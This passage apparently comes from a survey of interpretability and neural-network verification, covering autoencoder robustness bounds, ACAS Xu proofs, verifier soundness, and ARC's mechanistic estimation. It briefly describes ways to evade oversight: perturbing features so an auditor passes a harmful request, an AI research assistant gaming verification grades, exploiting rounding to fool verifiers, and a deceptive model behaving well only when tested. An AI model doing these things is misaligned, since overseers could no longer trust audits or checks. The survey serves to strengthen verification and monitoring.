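Ladner and Althoff picked a word with many meanings in each of their test sentences and rephrased the text before it. They made minor changes by replacing one word with a synonym, medium changes by replacing every content word, and major changes by having a language model rewrite the sentence. They ran all the variants through the model under study and recorded the vector at the chosen word. The smallest and largest values of each vector entry give a range, and together these ranges form a box. They then searched the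 box for the vector that changes the 20 strongest features the most.

The Jaccard index measures how much the old and new lists overlap. It is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, so if 14 of the 20 features stay, the index is 14/26, or 0.54.

| Model | Copy | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
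| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These are averages over layers. The GPT-2 autoencoder fell to 0.05 in its worst layer, meaning it kept about 2 of 20 features. Ladner and Althoff's headline figure of a 95% drop comes from that layer. No other copy fell below 0.12.

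The bounds cover vectors in a box, and most of those vectors probably don't come from any sentence. Ladner and Althoff's main example has the same problem. It starts from the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." In Gemma 2 2B, four of the request's eight strongest features had biological labels, such as mold growth and cellular processes. A search inside the box found a vector that pushed all four out of the top eight, so an auditor who read only the features might let the request through. That vector didn't come from a reworded sentence, although Ladner and Althoff present the change as the effect of a synonym, such as "somebody" for "someone".

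Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that replacing a single word with a synonym removed about 30% of the overlap between the active features, but never switched off any of the individual features they tracked.

### Delta-equivalence

An attack can show that a copy is bad, but not that it is good. To state a guarantee, Ladner and Althoff define a set X of inputs using embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. For each word in a sentence, they take the embeddings of all its synonyms and every point between them, and X contains every combination of these choices. Listing the sentences would be impractical, since ten words with five options each give almost 10 million versions.

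Ideally, a verifier would pass X through the model and obtain H_k, a set containing every vector that can reach layer k. A copy of that layer is δ-equivalent to the original on H_k if, for every h in H_k, each entry of

h − SAE(h), or MLP(h) − TC(h) for a transcoder,

lies between −δ and δ. Verifiers can't yet handle the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff use the box of recorded vectors as H_k.

To check the property, they build a difference network that runs the MLP and the transcoder on the same input and subtracts one output from the other. Hadad and colleagues combined a circuit with its model in a similar way. For an autoencoder, the first branch passes h through unchanged instead of running the MLP.

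An attack gives a lower bound on the largest difference between a model and its copy, and a verifier gives an upper bound. For example, suppose the model computes m(x) = max(0, x), the copy computes t(x) = max(0, x − 0.2), and x lies between −1 and 1. The largest difference is 0.2. An attack that tries x = 0.1 finds a difference of 0.1, which proves that the largest difference is at least 0.1. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic bounds m between 0 and 1 and t between 0 and 0.8, which proves that the largest difference is at most 1.

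Like α,β-CROWN, Ladner and Althoff's verifier CORA gets closer by using linear bounds, in this case two parallel lines around each nonlinear step:

0.5x ≤ m(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5
0.4x − 0.08 ≤ t(x) ≤ 0.4x + 0.4

Subtracting these shows that m(x) − t(x) lies between 0.1x − 0.4 and 0.1x + 0.58, so the gap is at most 0.68.

This calculation would normally be slow with 24,576 features, but a copy has only one nonlinear step, and for a box the verifier can compute the exact range of each feature's score. It can then multiply everything out into a single 768-by-768 matrix plus an error band. To find the smallest δ it can prove, the program starts at 100, halves δ after each success, doubles it after each failure, and then narrows the range. A typical sentence and layer took 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

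### Larger gaps in later layers

For layer 1 of GPT-2, the verifier proved that the autoencoder's output typically stays within 1 of the model's vector in every entry. Ladner and Althoff saw changes of about the same size in the model's own vectors when they altered the input. In later layers the gap grows so large that they doubt the features mean much. The lower bounds from attacks grow as well, so a loose verifier can't fully explain the increase. The gap is usually larger for transcoders, which have to reproduce a computation instead of their own input.

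The autoencoders for the other four models show the same trend. The largest, for Llama 3.2 1B, has 131,072 features and keeps only the 32 with the highest scores, so the verifier has to account for every feature that might be among those 32. In layer 1, the median gap is between 0.055 and 0.225 for minor paraphrases and between 0.19 and 1.9 for major ones.

However, δ is an absolute error. If vectors in later layers have larger entries, or paraphrases spread them further apart, δ can grow even if the copy is no worse in proportion. A large δ also doesn't show that the error affects the model's answer. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, studied that effect by replacing a layer's vector with the autoencoder's version and letting the rest of the model run:

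model's average loss ≤ loss with the copy + average change caused by the copy + allowances for unseen features and sampling error

In Llama-3-8B, later layers were easier to certify, partly because the layers after them amplified the error less. In GPT-2 Small, depth made little difference. This guarantee covers much more of the model's computation than δ-equivalence does, but it is statistical and concerns average text, so it does not protect against a deliberately chosen input. It also only has to beat uniform guessing among all tokens to count as non-vacuous.

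*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives another reason to doubt transcoders in late layers. Six transcoders for Gemma 3 models matched the MLP's response to small changes less well than a selection of the MLP's own neurons did. Researchers may not always need a learned copy. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the neuron signals in one large model have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *I Can See Everything* (2026), calls the work solid but overstated in some ways. If Cammarata is right, auditors could read many neurons directly, with no copying error to bound.

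### Training a copy that is easier to verify

Ladner and Althoff also retrained the copies to make the gap smaller. Their verification-aware training uses a method from Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*. Ordinary training measures the error at one input at a time. Set-based training computes an enclosure of all the outputs that a region of inputs can produce, and penalizes both the error at its center and its size:

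loss = 0.9 × (error at the center) + 0.1 × (size of the enclosure)

In layer 6 of GPT-2, this cut the autoencoder's median certified bound by about 90%, to around 50, but the bound stayed above 870 for a quarter of the sentences. Ladner and Althoff also report that the volume of possible errors shrank by a factor of about 10⁷⁷⁹, which is equivalent to only a tenfold reduction in each of 768 directions.

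They also tested boxes in which every entry varies by the same radius. The table gives median certified bounds for the layer-6 autoencoder. Adversarial training, the usual alternative, trains the copy on the worst inputs an attack can find.

| Radius | Original copy | Adversarial training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 174 | 94.6 |
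| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

Retraining made the bound almost three times worse at the smallest radius. The retrained copy loses some accuracy close to the original sentence but has smaller errors further away. It also uses about 14 features at a time instead of 74. Ladner and Althoff count this as a gain in interpretability, although the existing labels describe the features before retraining and may no longer fit.

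An AI research assistant could do this kind of retraining and be graded on δ, but δ alone would be easy to game. Since x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x), an autoencoder with two features for each of the 768 entries can reproduce every vector exactly. Its δ is 0, but its features are just the original entries split by sign. Grading only on whether the same features stay active would also be easy to game, because a copy that always activates the same harmless features would get a perfect score even if it reproduced the vectors poorly. A program can measure δ, stability and the number of active features together, but none of these measurements establishes that the features' labels are right.

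### Whether the copy or the model is unstable

The features' score ranges also guarantee that a feature stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible score. In the layer-6 autoencoder, only 2 or 3 of the original top 20 features pass this test, even after retraining. The others may also stay, because the test combines worst cases that may never occur together.

Some of the instability comes from the model. GPT-2 changes its predicted next token for 21% of the minor paraphrases, so its internal vectors must differ in those cases. A perfect copy would reflect that difference, so features that stayed the same could be a sign of a bad copy. Ladner and Althoff therefore think it reasonable to attribute the remaining instability to the model.

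That goes further than their evidence. The prediction stays the same for the other 79% of minor paraphrases, and Li and colleagues found cases where the features changed but the information in the model did not. They trained simple classifiers on the model's own activations to detect, for example, whether a request is harmful. Then they replaced or added one token, chosen to disrupt the autoencoder's features. The classifiers missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. These concepts were broad, so finer details may still have changed.

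Some features also drop out because of how the autoencoder selects them. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied autoencoders that keep a fixed number of top-scoring features. In the largest one they trained on GPT-2, common features stayed active in 96% of paraphrases, but rare ones in only 59%. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and those furthest from it 0.6% of the time. Ladner and Althoff's top-20 lists have a similar cutoff, so a feature that slips from 20th to 21st place counts as lost even if its score has hardly changed.

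### From one layer to the whole model

Each of Ladner and Althoff's proofs covers one layer and one box. The box encloses the vectors from the paraphrases they ran, but there is no proof that it contains the vectors for every synonym in X. An untried sentence could produce a vector outside the box, where the bound doesn't apply.

Ladner and Althoff propose to close this gap one block at a time, where a block is an attention layer and the MLP after it. The first box would contain X. For each block, the verifier would compute a set enclosing all possible outputs and check that it fits inside the next block's box. If every set fits, the bounds hold for every sentence in X. So far this is only a plan. The box for layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, is about five times too small, and enlarging it could make the bound much looser. In the uniform test, increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the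 bound for the retrained copy from about 95 to 18,000. Ladner and Althoff also suggest giving the verifier more time, or retraining the language model itself so that its outputs spread less.

The paper's Lean proofs show that the steps Ladner and Althoff added to the verifier, such as the shortcut that multiplies out the copy, never leave out a possible output. They don't check the reported values of δ. The soundness of CORA itself, which runs in MATLAB, is still an assumption, so CORA is part of the trusted base. Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to write the Lean proofs, so the proofs are a small example of machine-checked alignment research produced with AI.

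## Proof-checked safety properties of learned controllers and other components

The proofs about circuits and sparse autoencoders all start from an account of what happens inside a network. An older line of research, which needs no such account, treats a network as a component that does a job, such as steering an aircraft, and proves that its outputs meet a written requirement.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. It originally used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft electronics, so its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can receive infinitely many inputs, and simulations can't rule out bad answers on the inputs they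 don't test. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that could rule out bad answers on those inputs too.

### One property of the aircraft networks

Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance ρ and direction θ to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading ψ relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs score the possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score. It selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose safe vertical separation (nine options).

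Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. One of them concerns an aircraft that is straight ahead and approaching. Its precondition is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 feet
−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians (within about 3.4° of straight ahead)
ψ ≥ 3.10 radians (π would be exactly head-on)
own speed ≥ 980 and other speed ≥ 960 feet per second

and its postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. The property applies to 42 of the networks. It leaves out three for cases in which the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay separated in height for at least 60 seconds.

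The precondition covers infinitely many encounters, but in all of them the aircraft are approaching each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and are less than a second from meeting. The strongest advisory is a turn of 3° per second, which would hardly move the aircraft in that time. The property therefore rules out an absurd answer, but it doesn't show that the network warns early enough to be useful.

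### Splitting cases on the sign of each neuron

To prove the property, the solver looks for a counterexample, an input that meets the precondition and gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the network is a linear function. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can then decide whether such an input exists.

Trying every combination of signs would mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids nearly all of them. It lets a neuron's output temporarily be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistency, and splits on that neuron's sign only after five repairs. Each split narrows the possible values of other neurons, leaving many with only one possible sign. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the signs of the rest.

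The head-on property holds for all 42 networks. The proofs took 52,080 splits and just under eight hours in total, or about 11 minutes per network. Assuming exact arithmetic, they guarantee that no input in the stated range makes "clear of conflict" the best-scoring advisory. They don't cover faulty sensor readings or rule out advice to turn in the wrong direction.

Another property failed, but the problem was in the specification. If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" should presumably never get the worst score, yet the solver found counterexamples for 35 of 36 networks. The networks strongly favor repeating their previous advisory, even when the other aircraft is distant, and people later judged this behavior acceptable.

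Verifiers have since become much faster. On one property, Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours for each network it could settle and timed out on four others. In the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe, three tools settled all 186 aircraft problems within the 116-second limit, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47.

### Controllers that stay within safe limits

A proof about one advisory doesn't show that a system stays safe over time. For that, researchers use a barrier function, which marks some of the system's states as safe. As a simple example, suppose a vehicle must stay within 2 meters of a line. At each step, the controller moves it halfway back to the line, and then the wind pushes it by up to 0.3 meters. Let the barrier function mark every position within 1 meter as safe. Two conditions have to hold:

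- Every marked position meets the requirement. This is true because 1 is less than 2.
- One step from any marked position leads to another marked position. This is true because the new distance is at most ½ × 1 + 0.3 = 0.8.

A vehicle that starts at a marked position therefore never leaves the marked region, however long it runs, even though the proof covers only a single step.

The competition includes a benchmark called cersyve, in which the barrier function is itself a neural network. The benchmark combines the barrier function, the controller, and a model of the system into a single network, so an ordinary verifier can check both conditions over the whole bounded range of states. The systems have two to six state variables, and the combined networks have 1,000 to 4,000 weights. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved the conditions for six networks and found counterexamples for the other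 six. The benchmark includes each barrier function before and after fine-tuning, which may explain the even split.

Stability is a related property, which means that the system returns to a target state after a disturbance. To prove it, researchers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target and falls everywhere else as the system moves. Without wind, the vehicle's distance from the line is such a function, because it halves at each step. Another benchmark concerns a learned controller for a small drone that moves in two dimensions. Each problem covers a ring of states in which the Lyapunov function V lies between two values:

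c₁ < V(state) < c₂

α,β-CROWN settled all 80 of these problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. But the drone in these proofs is also a neural network, trained to approximate the physics of a real one. A real drone may behave differently.

An AI research assistant could propose a controller with a barrier function, and a verifier could grade both without any explanation of how the controller works. The grade would have to depend on the size of the region marked safe as well as on the two conditions, because a barrier function that marks no states as safe leaves nothing to check and so satisfies both.

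### False proofs from verifiers

Such a grade is also only as reliable as the verifier. Exact fractions would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers, which computers round after every operation. Reluplex regularly measured the accumulated error and restored its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledged that these checks and corrections raise confidence in the answer but don't guarantee that it is correct.

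Some more recent verifiers still give false proofs. One benchmark in the 2025 competition consists of 50 problems, each with a well-hidden counterexample, so every reported proof is false. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs, and CORA, which Ladner and Althoff used to bound the errors of sparse autoencoders, reported 18.

The competition's scoring didn't reliably catch such mistakes. Kaulen and colleagues noticed that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another because the computers rounded differently. They therefore published two sets of scores, one requiring a counterexample to work exactly when the organizers reran it and the other allowing it to miss by one in a million. Under the exact rule, NeuralSAT and CORA earned points for their false proofs. On 200 problems about photographs in 100 classes, a tool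 called NNV came first under the exact rule with 190 reported proofs, but last under the tolerant rule, which counted 19 of them as wrong.

For 2026, Ladner and colleagues changed the rule again. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the specified range. If its output falls short of a violation by less than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against other tools' proofs. This makes the scoring more consistent, but a false proof still earns points when nobody finds a valid counterexample. Another reason for caution is that an AI system largely wrote Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

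### Certificates that a simpler program can check

One remedy is to have the verifier produce a certificate, so that only the program that checks it has to be trusted. Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, but according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the size of a proof that none exists can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

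Marabou, a verifier from several of the researchers behind Reluplex, records its proof as a tree. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) explains the format. Each branching point is a split on one ReLU, and each leaf lists multipliers that combine the network's equations into a contradiction.

The two-neuron network y = h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = max(0, x + 1) and h₂ = max(0, x), gives a very small tree. To prove y ≤ 1.5 for x from −1 to 1, the verifier assumes y > 1.5. Since x + 1 is never negative in this range, h₁ = x + 1, and only h₂ needs a split. In both leaves, the multipliers 1, 1 and −1 add the equations y − h₁ + h₂ = 0 and h₁ − x = 1 and subtract the equation for h₂.

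| Leaf | Equation for h₂ | Result | Why it contradicts y > 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | h₂ = 0 | y − x = 1 | y is at most 1 |
| x ≥ 0 | h₂ − x = 0 | y = 1 | y is exactly 1 |

The checker does these additions, compares the results with the allowed ranges and confirms that the leaves cover both signs.

The trees for the aircraft networks are far larger. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports certificates for 113 of 180 aircraft problems, with 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per certificate. Many of the other problems probably have no proof, since the competition's tools found many counterexamples. Marabou's own checker accepted more than 99.99% of the leaves, and a solver that the researchers trusted confirmed the rest.

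This checker is simpler than the verifier but shares some of its weaknesses. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers. The original version, described in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), didn't cover preprocessing, in which Marabou simplifies the problem before the recorded proof begins. An error there could produce a valid proof about the wrong problem.

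The Imandra checker replaces the C++ program with one written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Its developers proved in Imandra that a contradiction accepted by the checker rules out every input in that leaf. Users then have to trust Imandra and the problem statement instead of the whole verifier. Kaulen and colleagues name proofs from every competing tool as a long-term goal, but the 2026 rules still don't require them.

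### Exact theorems and rounded computations

Even a perfect checker can approve a theorem that fails when the network runs. Take a network with one neuron:

h = max(0, x + 100,000,000)
y = h − 100,000,000

If y = (x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000, then y = x in exact arithmetic, so y is provably at least 0.5 for every x from 0.5 to 1. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so a computer using them rounds x + 100,000,000 to 100,000,000 and outputs 0 for every x in that range.

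Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, but an optimizer rewarded for passing a verifier might find them. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard have already exploited numerical error to refute verified robustness claims, in a 2020 paper that George and colleagues cite. Some verifiers allow for rounding. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, is designed to do so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

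TorchLean, which George and colleagues released in February 2026, addresses rounding and the translation between programs. It keeps a single description of the network in Lean and uses it to run the network, compute gradients and check proofs. This helps with mistakes that change what a network computes but still let it run. For example, a faulty attention mask can let a language model use later tokens in its input. A separate verifier might then prove a property of the network with the correct mask, while users run the faulty one.

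The same description can work with exact real numbers, intervals or 32-bit floating-point numbers. For 32-bit numbers, TorchLean defines each basic operation in Lean bit by bit, including how it handles special values such as infinity. It also proves that each operation's result equals the exact result after rounding, as long as the numbers stay within the normal finite range. Further theorems add up the rounding errors through a network, so a proof in real numbers can carry over to this definition of 32-bit arithmetic.

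The remaining assumption is that a physical chip follows that definition. Graphics processors make this harder to justify because they may add the same numbers in a different order on different runs, which changes the rounding. TorchLean can run networks on graphics processors, but Lean's proofs don't cover that code.

The precise arithmetic is also very slow. In one test, the developers refined a learned controller by searching for states that violate its stability condition. The search took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's 32-bit definition, roughly 80,000 times longer. For larger jobs, TorchLean can use Lean's fast built-in numbers, but Lean's kernel can't reason about their values. The checks of handwritten-digit networks used these fast numbers, so their results depend on the built-in arithmetic as well as on the kernel.

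### How large the verified networks are

The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems about 553 networks, and α,β-CROWN came first again. In the full results from 2025, its success depended on the kind of problem.

| Network | Weights | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | Lyapunov function falls | 80 of 80 |
| Controllers with barrier functions | 1,000–4,000 | marked states stay safe | 12 of 12 |
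| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | paraphrases keep their label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | advisories over ranges of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | altered image keeps its label | 125 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | altered image keeps its label | 129 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | altered image keeps its label | 18 of 18 |

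The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to what verifiers can do. VGG16, with 138 million weights, looks easier to verify in the table than a transformer with 70,000, partly because the problems aren't equally hard. Some of the VGG16 problems change only a single pixel. For the transformers, the benchmark's designers removed images that a simple method could already verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample. Attention also makes transformers harder to verify. The properties that cover a system's whole range of states all concern networks with a few thousand weights or fewer.

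A new specification format can express more kinds of property, including those that involve two networks or two runs of the same one. For example, a researcher could use it to ask whether a retrained controller always agrees with the old one. The 2026 competition included two aircraft benchmarks available only in this format.

### Local robustness and the properties alignment needs

Most of the image problems concern local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input don't change the network's answer. For the transformers, each color value may change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. A proof of robustness for one photograph of a cat doesn't cover other photographs or show that the network recognizes cats in general.

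Alignment researchers would want properties that cover every situation in which a failure matters and that define what counts as harm. The aircraft and controller properties come closer to this because distance, speed and position define both the situations and the harm, while honesty has no such definition.

Verifying the two sentence classifiers in this benchmark comes closer to verifying alignment. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human when someone asks, and one classifier is meant to recognize such questions. The other concerns medical safety. The benchmark's designers took questions that a classifier should recognize, generated paraphrases with a language model and other methods, and turned each version into a list of 30 numbers. The property to verify is that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the smallest box that contains all versions of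 a question. α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 boxes and found counterexamples in 647.

As with Ladner and Althoff's boxes, a counterexample may match no real sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers. Even a perfect classifier would only detect the question, and the chatbot could still answer it dishonestly. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger language systems. The filter would have a proved property, but the larger system's answers would remain unverified.

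## Estimating what a network does: a graded task without a proof

ARC has given up worst-case proofs, whose guarantees weaken with every layer, but kept automatic scoring. It wants mechanistic estimates, which are estimates of a network's average behavior deduced from its structure, without sampling inputs or proving how large the error is. If a slower method can provide the true average, a program can grade an estimate by how far it is from that average.

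### Why sampling fails for rare catastrophes

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* begins with a simple training scheme. A second AI system, the catastrophe detector, labels each of the model's outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. Developers search for the kinds of input most likely to cause a catastrophe, and train the model to make catastrophes less likely on them. Both steps need the detector's average output, which is the probability of a catastrophe. Developers could estimate it by running the model on random inputs and counting the catastrophes, but if catastrophes are rare, the count will almost always be zero.

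Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once. Each holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the model and the detector shows that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Finding a single case by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating each condition separately takes about three million runs in total, and fewer if one understands how the conditions arise.

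A worst-case proof that couldn't establish independence could show only that catastrophes are no more common than the rarest condition, which has a probability of one in a million. The estimate is a trillion times lower, but it depends on the conditions actually being independent. If all three always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, and no one could detect the error from the estimate alone.

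ARC doesn't expect people to understand the structure. An explanation may be as large and unreadable as the network, as long as an algorithm can use it to produce the estimate.

### What makes an estimate mechanistic

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is that an estimator must never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. For example, suppose a network takes n bits as input, and a crude analysis suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator then runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2ⁿ, because it must keep the estimate of 0 for all the inputs it hasn't tested. If the network really does always output 1, ARC expects that there is a short explanation, and the estimator may answer 1 only once it has that explanation.

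In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of ARC suggests why this rule could help against deception. A deceptive model may behave well whenever someone tests it, so an estimator that extrapolates from tests will overestimate how well it behaves the rest of the time. Winer applies the rule to every part of the model as well as to the whole. The estimator may still use random numbers to choose which parts to examine closely.

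### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. Let M(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c is a second input called the context. The matching sampling principle states that every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of weights has an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to that of the weights, such that for every ε > 0:

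running time of G ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × (time to run M once)

E_c[ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])² ] ≤ ε² · E_c[ Var_x M(c, x) ]

and G is mechanistic. The right-hand sides describe sampling. With ε = 0.01, for instance, they give the time needed for 10,000 random runs and the expected squared error of their average.

ARC asks only that an estimator match sampling, because some facts about a network have no explanation. Its example is a circuit that depends on only 10 input bits and, by chance, outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations. No structure explains why the figure is 49% instead of 50%, so the estimator has to check combinations one by one, much as a sampler would. Trained networks have far more structure, and ARC hopes a method that matches sampling on every network would easily beat it on trained ones.

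The first version of the principle had no context and was trivial to satisfy, because the explanation could contain the average output and G could copy it. With contexts, G has to estimate a different average for each random c. A 100-bit context has about 10³⁰ possible values, far too many for an explanation roughly as large as the network to list the average for each. Such an explanation can help G with a typical context only by describing something that many of the averages have in common.

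The principle still doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the explanation. A second version therefore requires a program that monitors the network's training and produces the explanation in about the time that training takes. Neither version requires G to check that the explanation is true. A proof checker rejects a bad certificate, but a bad explanation can be detected only by its large error, and only if someone can measure that error.

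### A 10-parameter model and its 40 bits of surprise

*AlgZoo* describes a collection of very small trained models, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released to see how far current methods are from this goal. The models ARC has studied longest are recurrent networks that return the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number at a time and update a few hidden values with the same weights at every step.

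The smallest has two hidden neurons, 10 weights and a list of only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it has to find the position of the smaller one. Rescaling the neurons, which doesn't change the outputs, makes both input weights +1 or −1. After the first number, the hidden values are max(0, x₀) and max(0, −x₀). If x₀ is positive, the second number turns them into

a = max(0, x₁ − p·x₀)
b = max(0, r·x₀ − x₁)

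where p is between 0 and 1 and r is at least 1. The model picks the second position if Δ = B·b − A·a is positive and the first if it is negative, where A and B are positive numbers from the output weights.

| Range of x₁ | Active neurons | Δ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| below p·x₀ | b | B(r·x₀ − x₁) | second position, correct |
| from p·x₀ to r·x₀ | a and b | (Ap + Br)·x₀ − (A + B)·x₁ | depends on the coefficients |
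| above r·x₀ | a | −A(x₁ − p·x₀) | first position, correct |

For negative x₀ there are three similar ranges. The model can go wrong only in the two middle ranges, where the correct answer switches exactly at x₁ = x₀. The model's answer switches there only if Ap + Br and A + B are equal. Training made them equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, so the model is wrong only in a thin wedge between the line x₁ = x₀ and the line where its answer switches.

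Both numbers come from a standard normal distribution, so every direction in the plane of x₀ and x₁ is equally likely, and the error rate is the wedges' share of a full circle. Near the diagonal, a difference in slope of 1/2,048 makes an angle of half that many radians. There are two wedges, one for each sign of x₀, so

error rate ≈ (1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1 in 13,000

which is very close to the measured rate. This took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The analysis also shows how to build a perfect model by hand: set p, r and the corresponding weights for negative x₀ to exactly 1, and A equal to B.

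ARC grades explanations by surprise accounting as well as by accuracy. Surprise accounting adds up, in bits, how unlikely the facts used in the explanation were and how surprising the model's performance still is given the explanation. A yes-or-no check with two equally likely outcomes adds one bit, and an equality that holds to within one part in 2¹¹ adds 11.

| What the explanation checks | Bits |
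|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer ranges | 4 |
| That the coefficients nearly match in the two middle ranges | 22 |

The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains because the calculation is nearly exact. The third row follows from the second, since the ratios of the coefficients in the outer ranges are those same four weights. A stricter count would therefore give 36 bits.

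ARC says it fully understands a model when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the model. Making the coefficients match probably took some optimization during training, so ARC considers 40 bits a plausible fit. The comparison is loose, because nobody has measured how many bits the training used. The criterion does penalize explanations that only list cases, because the number of ranges grows exponentially with the network's depth, and checking them all would soon take more bits than the weights contain.

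### From 32 parameters to 432

The next model has four hidden neurons and 32 weights, takes a list of three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. Going through every case would already take too much computation, so the ARC researchers combined cases where the weights were nearly symmetric. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and believe they more or less understand the model. They also built a version by hand with 99.99% accuracy.

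The 432-parameter model has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC has put substantial effort into it without success. Some of its neurons are easy to read. Neuron 2 approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. Others store the largest number with one position left out. These values are useful because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and the new maximum is then the second largest number. For the list 3, 7, 5, leaving out each number in turn gives maximums of 7, 5 and 7. ARC used this idea to build a model with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99% of the time.

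However, the researchers could explain only 5 of the trained model's 16 neurons in this way. Most of the others have many strong connections, and the approximation errors build up, as they did in the proofs about group arithmetic. The researchers knew a good algorithm for the task but couldn't tell from it how often this network gets the task right. ARC therefore set a public challenge to estimate the model's accuracy mechanistically at least as well as sampling can with the same computation. A method has to work on average over many copies of the model with noise added to their weights, so that a lucky guess can't win.

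*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, August 2026) still described explaining the AlgZoo models as a huge milestone that ARC had not reached. A commenter on the post claimed to have explained the 432-parameter model, with a calculated accuracy of 0.953019 that exactly matched the sampled accuracy. The exact match is a reason for doubt, because two separate measurements would need more than 100 billion random runs to agree reliably to six digits. The commenter may have calculated the accuracy by sorting the errors in the same sample the calculation was supposed to predict. The commenter has kept the code private.

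### Random networks and the White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random weights as the base case and each step of training as the inductive step, which he expects to be much harder. The method for random networks, cumulant propagation, comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). Cumulants are summary statistics of a distribution, such as its mean, its variance and higher-order measures of its shape. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, keeping only as many as the computing budget allows.

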